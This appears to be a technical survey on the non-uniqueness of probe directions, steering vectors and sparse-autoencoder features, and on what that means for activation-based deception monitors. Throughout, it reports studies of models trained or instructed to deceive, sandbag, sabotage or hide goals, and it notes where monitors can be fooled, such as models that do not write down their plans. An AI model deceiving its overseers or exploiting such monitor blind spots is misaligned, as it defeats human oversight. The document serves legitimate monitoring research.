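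Researchers often compare probes by the angle between their lists of weights. For a monitor, it matters more whether the probes give similar readings to the same cases. The correlation between the readings of two probes is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the table of covariances among the activations. The angle depends on the weights alone, so it can be a very poor guide to this correlation.

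For example, a probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the first of two activations and is perpendicular to a probe with weights (0, 1), which reads only the second. If the two activations are standardized and correlate at 0.9, the probes' readings also correlate at 0.9. Nearly parallel probes can also give quite different readings. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.2) are only 11° apart, but if the two activations are uncorrelated and the second has ten times the standard deviation of the first, the probes' readings correlate at just 0.45. If the readings are normally distributed, the perpendicular probes rank 14% of pairs of cases in opposite orders, and the nearly parallel probes 35%.

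(The angles between sets of factor scores for the school tests don't have this problem, because they were angles between the scores themselves. The angle between two lists of weights measures correlation only if all the activations are uncorrelated and have the same variance.)

Σ also depends on which cases the developer collects. The probes (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) agree perfectly on any test set where the third activation is constant, but they can disagree badly on real traffic where it varies.

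### Harmful intent in twelve models

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives a detailed example of different directions that detect the same thing. The study covers 12 small open-weight models from four families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version, and an "abliterated" version with weights edited to stop it refusing requests. Each probe was trained on 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary ones. The Llama 3.2 models have 2,048 activations per layer, so their probes had the 1,848 free directions calculated above.

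The probes nevertheless worked well. The best method had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its AUROC was about 0.96 when separating ordinary prompts from harmful ones in two datasets not used in training. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from prompts because all the harmful training prompts ended in a full stop and almost none of the ordinary ones did. Otherwise, a classifier using only final punctuation would have had an AUROC above 0.99.

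A small change in direction affected the results at a strict threshold. A simpler probe, computed by subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, differed in direction from the best probe by 9° on average. Its AUROC of 0.975 was almost as high, but it caught only 70.6% of harmful prompts at the 1% threshold.

Changing how a probe reads the prompt had a much larger effect on the direction. In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared a probe that took the maximum of each activation over the prompt's tokens with one that read only the final token, after the markers that tell the model to begin its reply. Their directions were 73° apart on average. Each probe then scored both kinds of activation. On final-token activations, the mean AUROC was 0.991 for the final-token probe and 0.983 for the maximum probe. On maximum activations, it was 0.940 for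 the final-token probe and 0.990 for the maximum probe.

These AUROCs limit how often the two probes can order a harmful and a harmless prompt differently. On final-token activations, one probe misorders 0.9% of such pairs and the other misorders 1.7%, so they can differ on at most 2.6%, even though the probes are 73° apart. But AUROC doesn't limit how differently they order two harmless prompts, or two harmful ones. The probes could rank the harmless prompts in completely different orders, and a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate depends on which of those prompts score highest.

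Llorente-Saguer also removed one direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The table gives averages over the four instruction-tuned models.

| Direction removed | Activations read by the new probe | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final token | Final token | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Final token | Maximum over tokens, with chat markers | 0.98 | 0.98 |
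| Final token | Maximum over tokens, plain prompt | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Maximum over tokens, plain prompt | Maximum over tokens, plain prompt | 0.99 | 0.60 |

(For what seems to be the same test as the first row, another table in the paper has higher results for Llama and Gemma, which would raise the 0.71 to 0.78.)

Removing the final-token direction ruins detection from the final token but leaves detection from the maximum activations intact. Llorente-Saguer concludes that each way of reading the prompt has its own concentrated direction, and that a probe doesn't identify the feature the model itself uses. The second conclusion is well supported, but the evidence for concentration is weaker because the result partly follows from the test's design. The removed direction is the difference between the average activations of the harmful and harmless training prompts. Removing it makes those averages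 equal, so no linear probe can then give one group higher readings on average.

Suppose each of two activations consists of the same signal plus its own noise. Either activation alone would make a good probe, and these two probes are at right angles. The group averages differ along (1, 1), and removing this direction leaves only the difference between the activations, in which the signal cancels out. A new probe would then fail, making it seem that the signal had only one direction.

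The last comparison was between the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model. In three of the four families, the two versions' directions were 17° to 39° apart, and using the base model's direction on the instruction-tuned model lowered the AUROC by at most 0.010. In Gemma 3, the directions were 73° apart. The transferred probe's AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for a probe trained on the instruction-tuned model, and at the 1% threshold it detected 17.5% of harmful prompts instead of 75.1%. An average angle of 73° between the two ways of reading a prompt had reduced performance much less. When Llorente-Saguer moved a probe from base Llama 3.2 to its abliterated version, the angle was 52° and the detection rate was slightly higher.

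### One direction or nearly a hundred

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo and colleagues found from 20 to nearly 100 deception directions, which seems to contradict the idea of a single concentrated direction. They had Qwen models argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and trained a logistic regression on the last token to distinguish the two kinds of argument. They then removed the probe's direction, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. Larger models generally took more rounds.

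The difference may come largely from what each study removed. Boxo and colleagues removed the direction of a fitted probe, which usually differs from the difference between the group averages, especially when there are thousands of activations and few examples. If two activations share a signal and the first probe uses only one of them, removing that probe's direction leaves the other activation untouched, so the next round finds another good probe. The same activations can therefore seem to contain one deception direction or two, depending on which direction is removed. The count also includes any direction that does better than chance, and the later ones may be weak.

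How the directions are related matters more for monitoring than how many there are. They could be redundant indicators of one property, each with its own noise, like several tests of the same ability. In that case, a developer should average their readings. If each of 20 readings correlates at 0.7 with the property and their errors are unrelated, the average correlates with it at 0.97. The directions could instead track different properties that happened to occur together in this dataset, such as the instruction to argue for a wrong answer and a strained tone. Averaging them would then give a mixture of properties that may be hard to interpret.

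Correlating two probes' readings on an ordinary test set wouldn't show whether they are redundant or rivals, since both kinds follow the labels. Suppose two probes each have an AUROC of 0.98, with normally distributed readings, equal spread in both classes, and unrelated errors. On a test set that is half deceptive, their readings would correlate at 0.68 just because both probes separate the classes. In traffic where one conversation in a thousand is deceptive, the correlation would be below 0.01. The probes would be no worse, but almost all the variation in their readings would be among honest conversations, where their readings are unrelated.

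Such a low correlation isn't necessarily a problem, because if the errors are unrelated, averaging the two readings raises the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.998. A better way to detect rivals is to test the probes on a kind of case missing from training, such as honest answers in a strained tone. Redundant probes should respond in the same way on average, while rivals should split into groups. The accuracy that Boxo and colleagues report for each round of removal doesn't show whether the probes are redundant or rivals.

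### Steering vectors

Another way to choose among directions is to test what they do. Researchers add a direction to the activations while the model is running and check whether its behaviour changes as expected, for instance whether it becomes more truthful. A direction used in this way is called a steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a proof that behaviour alone can't single one out:

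1. For small changes, adding αv to the activations changes the model's outputs by about αJv. Here α is the strength of the steering, and J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each activation.
2. Suppose later layers ignore some direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0.
3. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v + v₀ has the same effect on the outputs as v. The same is true if we multiply v₀ by any number, which gives infinitely many steering vectors.

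The proof is correct if a direction like v₀ exists, but that isn't guaranteed. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, far more than the number of activation dimensions, so every direction could have some effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and later layers would have to ignore v₀ on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most directions are inert because the activations of Llama 3.1 8B varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. However, they measured this on 200 prompts, whose activations can't span more than 200 dimensions in any model. As they acknowledge, they also didn't verify that later layers ignore the dimensions in which activations barely vary.

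The experiments covered two models, Llama and Qwen, and five traits, including formality and truthfulness. The researchers added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and scored the resulting text with trait classifiers. The scores changed by only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Steering vectors found by two different methods also had similar effects, even though the two vectors for sentiment in Llama pointed in largely opposite directions.

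The perpendicular vectors did change the model's raw outputs. Steering Qwen towards formality moved its scores for the next token by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores further still, by 57.8, but this is expected because the replacement also removes the original vector's effect. Later layers were therefore responding to the perpendicular vectors, but the trait classifiers weren't sensitive to the resulting changes.

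The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the proof does, that many steering vectors do equally well on a coarse measure of behaviour. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an abstract that makes much the same argument, lists extra assumptions that could make the vector unique, including sparsity, statistical independence, and consistency across layers or environments. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not test whether imposing such constraints works in practice.

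Steering vectors don't score cases, so this ambiguity doesn't by itself make monitors disagree. It can do so if a developer defends a deception probe by showing that steering along its direction makes the model more honest. If v passes this check, so does v + v₀. But activations may vary along v₀ even if later layers ignore it, so v and v + v₀ can give the same conversation different scores when used as probes.

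### Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds

Sparse autoencoders are the closest counterpart of factor analysis in this field. They describe activations as sums of a few features from a large set, and they need no labels. Each feature has a direction, which corresponds to a column of loadings, and each case has a coefficient for each feature, which corresponds to a factor score. The autoencoder computes these coefficients from the activations, so they are components and there is no unobserved s. But training starts from random weights, and a different random seed can produce a different set of features.

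In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the learned features differ. They trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They then matched the features of the two autoencoders as closely as possible in two ways, once by the directions that features add to the reconstruction and once by the weights that detect them. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

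Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so a plausible description of a feature doesn't guarantee that another run would find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the training objective, which isn't convex and has many local optima. They regard the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model really uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears across runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Longer training shrank the rarely recurring group, but its share had levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

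The unstable features rarely came back individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had distinct directions and 20 shared a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This resembles the rotation of verbal and mathematical factors much more than it resembles factor score indeterminacy, because different runs seem to produce different features within the same plane.

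The unstable features in GPT-2 were active less often than the stable ones and mostly responded to surface patterns, such as fragments of words. Removing them made little difference to the model's predictions. That is reassuring about the autoencoder as a whole, but a developer who wants to use one feature as a deception monitor would have to check that the feature reappears when the autoencoder is trained with different seeds.

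More data might eventually make the runs converge on the same directions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that this happens under certain conditions, one of which is that the best possible solutions all share a single set of features. It also shows that, with limited data, the two criteria used by Paulo and Belrose can match a feature to the same partner even when the two features' directions are only moderately similar.

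### Agreement on the same cases

Paulo and Belrose matched features by their weights, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Llorente-Saguer compared angles and AUROCs, and Boxo and colleagues measured accuracy. None of these measures shows how closely two scores agree on the same case. Two recent studies of sparse autoencoders and one comparison of deception probes come closer to measuring this.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of agreement in two vision models and two small language models. They paired features from different runs by direction, then calculated the cosine between the directions and the correlation between the coefficients on the same inputs. Their own method, which finds the best coefficients for each input separately instead of using one quick formula, averaged 0.84 for cosine and 0.78 for correlation. They report that these are 17.6% and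 35.9% higher than the averages for six existing methods, which puts those averages at about 0.71 and 0.57.

These correlations are the closest equivalent to a correlation between two sets of factor scores. For the four school tests, γ was also 0.57, so matched features from existing autoencoders agreed on average only about as well as the two most different solutions for g. The new method's 0.78 is close to the correlation between two solutions for g built from independent random numbers. Comparing directions is again not enough, because one existing method's directions were nearly as consistent as the new method's, but its coefficients were much less consistent.

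High agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are correct, since every run could produce the same wrong features. But in artificial data with known features, Choi and colleagues found that methods with more consistent coefficients also recovered the true coefficients better (a correlation of 0.99). They don't know whether their results extend to models with billions of parameters.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asked whether matched features do the same thing when someone removes them from a vision model. The squared difference between what two features contribute at the edited layer, relative to the size of the first contribution, is

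1 + r² − 2rck,

where c is the cosine between their directions, k is the cosine between their coefficients across all the image tokens, and r is the ratio of the sizes of the coefficients. Li's main test allowed a relative difference of up to 0.25 in the model's final output. If we apply the same limit at the edited layer, even two features with identical directions and equal sizes (c = 1 and r = 1) need a k of at least 0.875.

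Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed the output test, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though the cosines between their directions and between their detecting weights were both above 0.7. Li also made copies of the autoencoders that kept every direction but shuffled the weights that detect the features, and none of the 640 pairs passed. A rule based on the formula wrongly predicted the outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 ordinary pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based only on cosines between weights.

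Natarajan and colleagues calculated the correlations between the scores of different deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. They treat a positive correlation as a sign of similar mechanisms and one near zero as a sign of independent types of deception. A positive correlation is the weaker evidence of the two, because any two probes that follow the labels will correlate to some extent. Some disagreement is also intended, since they designed the probes for different types of deception. To find out how much probes like A and B disagree, a developer would have to train several probes that perform equally well on the same test sets, then correlate their scores on new conversations, separately for honest and deceptive ones.

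## When the labels fit more than one concept

Even an unlimited number of training examples may not show which of two properties a probe detects. Suppose a developer trains a deception probe on a model that lies whenever the prompt tells it to and never otherwise. Every deceptive example is also an example of obeying an instruction to lie. This problem is called aliasing. The two properties coincide throughout the training data, so no fit to those data can tell them apart. To find out which one the probe detects, the developer needs conversations in which only one of them is present, such as one with an unprompted lie.

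### An ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* studies aliasing in a simple game. A language model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its system prompt. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter. Each trial randomly assigns one letter to 0 and another to 1, so the bit can't be inferred from the letter alone.

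| User | True bit | Answer the game prescribes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the two ally rows, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. A probe trained only on allies therefore gets the same labels whether its developer wants it to read the true bit or the prescribed answer.

The main experiment used Gemma 2 9B. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and for deceiving rivals, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. The rest of the experiment went as follows:

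1. Run 1,000 trials and record the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.
2. Train one probe to predict the true bit from about 350 ally trials.
3. Train another to predict the true bit from 700 trials with both kinds of user.
4. Test both probes on about 150 other rival trials.

At the final layer, the ally-only probe had a mean AUROC of 0.006 across three separately trained copies of the model. The mixed probe had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three.

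The mixed probe shows that the model still represented the true bit. A developer with only the first result might conclude that the model had stopped representing it or had learned to hide it. The ally-only probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly by the prescribed answer, which is always the opposite of the truth for a rival. Its AUROCs for the two labels must therefore add up to 1, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is the same result as 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

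The labels don't determine which property an ally-only probe will follow. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-only probes still tracked the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The property also depends on the layer. In the main experiment, the ally-only probe ranked rival trials perfectly by the truth at some earlier layers and reversed the ranking only at later ones. Because the main model always gave rivals the answer the game called for, the probe could instead have been following a third property, the answer the model was about to give.

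### Why ordinary validation misses it

Developers usually check a probe on examples held out from the training set. If all the examples involve allies, a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe will both pass.

This happened with Llama 3.1 8B, which was instructed, rather than specially trained, to deceive rivals. The study compared a probe trained on one reference wording of the instruction with probes retrained for each of 14 other wordings. For one of these, the reference and retrained probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs were 0.986 and 0.080. The two probes are a real example of the imagined probes A and B, except that we can tell from the rival trials which one tracks the truth.

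Retraining the probes also made the model look more changeable than it was. Across the 14 wordings, the retrained probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the reference probe's stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Someone who saw only the retrained probes' scores might think some wordings had reversed how the model represents truth.

The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, because the mixed probe had twice as many training examples as the ally-only probe and the study did not compare probes with equal numbers. The mixed probe may also have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt, since it reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 4. In a harder version, an instructed model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe was then at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, but no model reliably deceived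 rivals in this version.

The larger practical problem is that the remedy requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, and a developer who has never caught the model lying may have none.

### Partial overlap

Labels can also overlap without being identical. Suppose half the trials instruct a model to be honest and half instruct it to lie. If the model lies at a rate of h under the honest instruction and d under the deceptive one, then "instructed to lie" and "lied" agree on a share of

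½[(1 − h) + d]

of the trials. In the game with rivals, Llama 3.1 8B lied 12% of the time under one honest instruction and 69% under the matching deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78% of trials. Gemma 2 9B followed both instructions perfectly, and the labels agreed on all of them.

Only trials on which the labels differ help tell the concepts apart. To collect 25 of these, a developer needs about 500 trials if the labels agree on 95%, and 2,500 if they agree on 99%. More obedient models require more trials because the labels agree more often, and no number is enough for a perfectly obedient model.

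The Goldowsky-Dill method avoids this overlap because none of its training examples contains a lie. However, its labels don't distinguish being instructed to be dishonest from intending to deceive, if the instruction produces an intention at all.

### Truth, probability and obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for aliasing in published probes by building three tests, each of which separates truth from something that usually accompanies it.

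- Likelihood: the prompt contains examples in which false answers earn points, so the model becomes more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- Persona belief: the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13.
- Compliance: only the false answer follows the formatting instruction. If the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

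On the compliance test with Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs below 0.4, meaning they tended to rate false answers that followed the instructions as more truthful than true answers that didn't. The remaining probe scored 0.956, but it ranked every pair backwards on the persona test.

The probe with the lowest compliance score, 0.032, had by far the largest training set, with 129,776 responses. In that set, truthful responses repeat information from the system prompt and dishonest ones contradict it. Truth therefore coincides with agreeing with the prompt, and adding more data of this kind would not separate the two.

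Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on simple facts, including questions with prompts that require a wrong answer. It had a perfect AUROC on all three tests. When true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, it scored 0.976, compared with 0.438 for the Goldowsky-Dill probe. This suggests that developers can remove an alias once they have identified it. But on Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 with the persona prompts. Something else must have caused this failure, and nobody has yet identified it.

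### Is deception one property?

Each probe discussed so far has had a single intended target, such as the true bit. A developer who wants to detect deception may not have a single target, because white lies, forged evidence and deliberate underperformance could be different states inside a model. A single deception score would then be a mixture of those states.

Natarajan and colleagues tested this by changing the instructions in the Goldowsky-Dill recipe. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth. They also wrote several controls and 34 pairs that reworded the general contrast. The table gives mean AUROCs over their ten deception datasets.

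| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The larger gain is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the probe for each dataset after seeing all 16 probes' results on it. Picking the best of 16 would raise the average even if the probes differed only by chance. To check for this, they chose a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so many of the differences are real.

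That doesn't yet show that a developer could choose the right probe in advance. When the researchers generated a new dataset for each type of deception, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with the two or three expected by chance. However, they made these datasets by instructing the model to deceive in a particular way, which is also how they trained the probes, so the result may not hold for a model that deceives without being told to.

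Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair's share was 71.0%. The evidence supports the claim that the instructions largely determine what the probe measures. Natarajan and colleagues go further and conclude that these probes detect deceptive intent and not the content of statements. But the choice of facts could have little effect, since each training pair uses the same fact on both sides, and the probe could be detecting any difference between the two instructions, not only intent.

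One of their own examples suggests a different reading. A model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to omit or downplay information. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which looks like another case of the alias between truth and compliance.

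The 16 types may reflect a few distinct properties rather than one universal property or 16 separate ones. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85, while the probe for counterfeit sources gave scores unlike those of any other probe.

### More types of lies and more complex probes

*Beyond Liars' Bench* added lies of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the training data, separately or mixed. The test sets covered lies about the model's identity, denials that it knew a user's gender, wrong answers to dangerous questions, and denials that it knew how to do something hazardous.

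No type of training lie was best for every test set, and the best type could change with the layer. At an early layer of Mistral Small 3.1, exaggerations worked best for lies about identity, fabrications for wrong answers, and omissions for denials of hazardous knowledge. The full mixture was never best. This is only weak evidence against mixing, because the training sample had only 1,000 of these examples, so a mixture had few of each type.

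More complex probes didn't solve the problem. On Mistral, a probe that could use products of pairs of activations averaged 0.42 over the test sets and two layers, compared with 0.47 for ordinary logistic regression. On Gemma 2 27B, it did somewhat better than logistic regression. A more flexible probe can represent a complicated boundary, but if two properties coincide in the training data, the added flexibility doesn't help determine which one the labels refer to.

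On denials of hazardous knowledge, most probes on Mistral had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually rated a false denial as more honest than an honest answer. The study concludes that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications. This may be true, but the ally and rival experiment shows that a result below chance can't establish it. The probes may have learned something that accompanies lying in the training data and honesty in this test set. For example, a denial may fit the model's safety training better than an admission does.

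A much larger mixture of training data can work. *Telling FIBS* used 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and its probes generally became better at detecting sabotage as the training set grew. The design of the examples probably helped too. Many begin with an honest or deceptive answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no, in all four combinations. A "yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, so if the combinations are equally common, neither the reply nor the earlier answer predicts the label by itself.

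### Which directions survive a change of setting

Yoo and Skapars asked whether a probe trained in one setting could work in others if it used only part of the activations. They started with the role-play probe for Llama 3.1 8B that had scored 0.706 on insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. They reduced the role-play activations to 100 principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible.

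A search then added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUROC in the new setting. The weights still came from role-play examples alone. With 8 to 15 components, depending on the setting, the probes did almost as well as probes trained in the new settings. The AUROC rose to about 0.93 on insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging.

The search needed labels from the new settings, and the role-play data could not easily replace them. Components with large weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full set of activations. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each component from the examples with the highest and lowest values, then judge whether the contrast would generalise. Using the 19 components it rated highest raised the AUROC on insider-trading reports to 0.881, 78% of the way to the search's result. On sandbagging,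 the AUROC rose only to 0.662, 25% of the way.

These results show that role-play examples contain enough information to build a useful probe for another setting, but they aren't evidence of a universal deception direction. Only five of the 100 components were selected for more than one setting, and random selections of the same sizes (13, 7 and 14) would produce three or four on average. The study also covers only one model and one source of training examples.

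### Why intent is hard to label

A developer could avoid many aliases by labelling intentions directly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples this requires. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A false statement alone doesn't show that the model was trying to do this.

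Some false statements are closer to reflexes than to attempts to deceive. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but the model may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. We could test whether the dog is trying to fool its owner by watching what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, we could change what the user knows and see whether the model's false answers change too.

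Instructed lies are easy to collect, but the model may only be doing what it was told. The label "deceptive" can also be doubtful when the model isn't told to lie. In an early version of one dataset, a user says that the correct answer to a biology question will help to build a weapon, and demands a single letter. A model that knows the answer but gives a wrong one is labeled "deceptive". Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which is hard to call an attempt to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on each kind of deception and tested them on the other, rather than assuming that the two are the same.

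Role-play raises a similar problem. In one test from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a story. It may have been writing a lie for a character, as an author does, without trying to deceive the reader.

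The model may also suspect that it is being tested. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it rarely guessed this for prompts from real applications. A model that thinks no one is being fooled may not intend to deceive. However, the question itself could have raised the suspicion, so these answers don't show whether the model suspected a test when it originally responded to the prompts.

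An apparent lie can also be an honest mistake. Researchers often ask a model something in a neutral setting and treat a contradictory answer under pressure as a lie. But the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. In contrast, Gemini dropped the roles it was given in the MASK benchmark almost every time someone told it to stop role-playing. "I am Qwen" may therefore have been sincere, even though Gemini would identify itself correctly in a neutral setting.

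The model's written reasoning is sometimes better evidence, because it may state a plan to deceive. But if developers take all their labels from such statements, they will label unstated deception "honest". The probe could then be detecting deceptive language in the reasoning rather than deception itself, and developers couldn't tell from the labels. This is another alias, and it would matter most for a model that had learned not to write down its plans.

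Even complete evidence about behaviour may not single out one belief or goal. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who has left a keycard at home. We could say he believes that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house. Several of these descriptions may predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which is correct. This is closer to Maraun's view of factor scores than to aliasing, because no further case would settle the matter. Smith and colleagues still think that strategic deception is identifiable in principle, as it is in some animals. They are most hopeful about AI agents, whose actions can contradict what they say.

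### When predicting conduct is enough

A developer might reply that a monitor only has to predict harmful conduct, not identify intentions. If an agent secretly copies confidential files, the company wants to know about it regardless of whether the agent was scheming, playing a role or following a reflex. Targeting conduct also covers cases that an intention probe could miss. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that a probe for inner conflict can miss harmful behaviour that involves no such conflict.

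*AgentDecept* takes its labels from what agents did and reported, and treats falsification, concealment and equivocation as separate targets. *Telling FIBS* looks for statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. Its best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents have a hidden harmful assignment, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

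These agents had instructions to carry out the hidden task, so the probe could have been detecting the instruction rather than the sabotage. The test partly rules this out because it counts a saboteur's steps before the sabotage as negative cases. The agent already had the instruction during those steps, so a probe that detected only the instruction would flag them too. The test can't show how well the probe would detect sabotage that nobody had asked for.

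It is enough for a probe to predict conduct if people can later establish what the model did, and if the test cases resemble those the monitor will see. The probe may then track a different concept that fits the same labels, as long as that concept continues to accompany the harmful conduct. For example, if a probe detects disobedience, and every agent that steals files is also disobeying its instructions, the probe will catch the thefts. It will miss thefts that an agent was instructed to commit, so the developer needs to include such thefts in the test cases.

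Matching the labels isn't enough if the conduct leaves no evidence a reviewer could check, or if the developer wants to know what the model would do in a situation that hasn't arisen. In both cases, the labels don't record what the developer wants to know, so the limit on what an outside criterion can show about an unobserved state applies again.

*Telling FIBS* includes one test of this harder kind. Two models deny having the same hidden goal. One was trained to have it and is lying, while the other is telling the truth. The transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can't tell which model is lying, but a probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a lie that the text doesn't. But the researchers could label the responses only because they knew which goal each model had acquired in training. A developer looking for a goal that arose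 by accident doesn't know this.

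## What equally good but conflicting scores mean for one flagged case

AUROC and correlation summarise many cases, but a reviewer who opens a flagged conversation is judging just that one. Two probes whose scores are highly correlated can still flag quite different conversations, because a monitor acts only on the highest scores. If a conversation is just above the threshold on one probe, a slightly lower score on the other can leave it unflagged by that probe's monitor.

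### How many flags two monitors share

Suppose two probes have normally distributed readings, and each monitor flags its top 1% of cases. The table shows how many flags the monitors share.

| Correlation between readings | Flags shared | Pairs of cases ranked in opposite orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 38% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 67% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 85% | 5% |

One monitor doesn't flag a third of the cases the other flags, even though their scores have a correlation of 0.95, which would look like near-perfect agreement in most research.

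These figures come from putting both readings on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the top 1% starts at 2.33. When the first probe reads x, the second probe's readings are normally distributed around rx with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. If r is 0.80 and x is 2.33, the second probe's readings average 1.86 with a standard deviation of 0.60, and 22% of them exceed 2.33. If x is 3, 55% do. Averaging over all cases above 2.33, most of which are close to it, gives 38%. A stricter threshold reduces the overlap. With the same correlation, the monitors would share only 26% of their top 0.1%.

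The calculation assumes that the two readings are jointly normal, which is doubtful at the extremes. If both probes give very high readings to a group of blatantly harmful requests, the monitors' flags will overlap more than the table indicates. The correlation also has to be measured on the traffic the monitors will run on, because it can be much higher on a test set where half the examples are deceptive.

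### An interval for one case

Suppose a score predicts some hidden state with a ρ² of 0.9, and the predicted value for one case is 1.5 standard deviations above average. The prediction error has a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32. On Bartholomew's view, and with normal distributions, the 95% interval for the true value is 1.5 ± 0.62, or about 0.88 to 2.12. The true value has a 94% chance of exceeding 1 and a 6% chance of exceeding 2. Without assuming the distribution's shape, Johnson's method gives a wider interval, 0.09 to 2.91.

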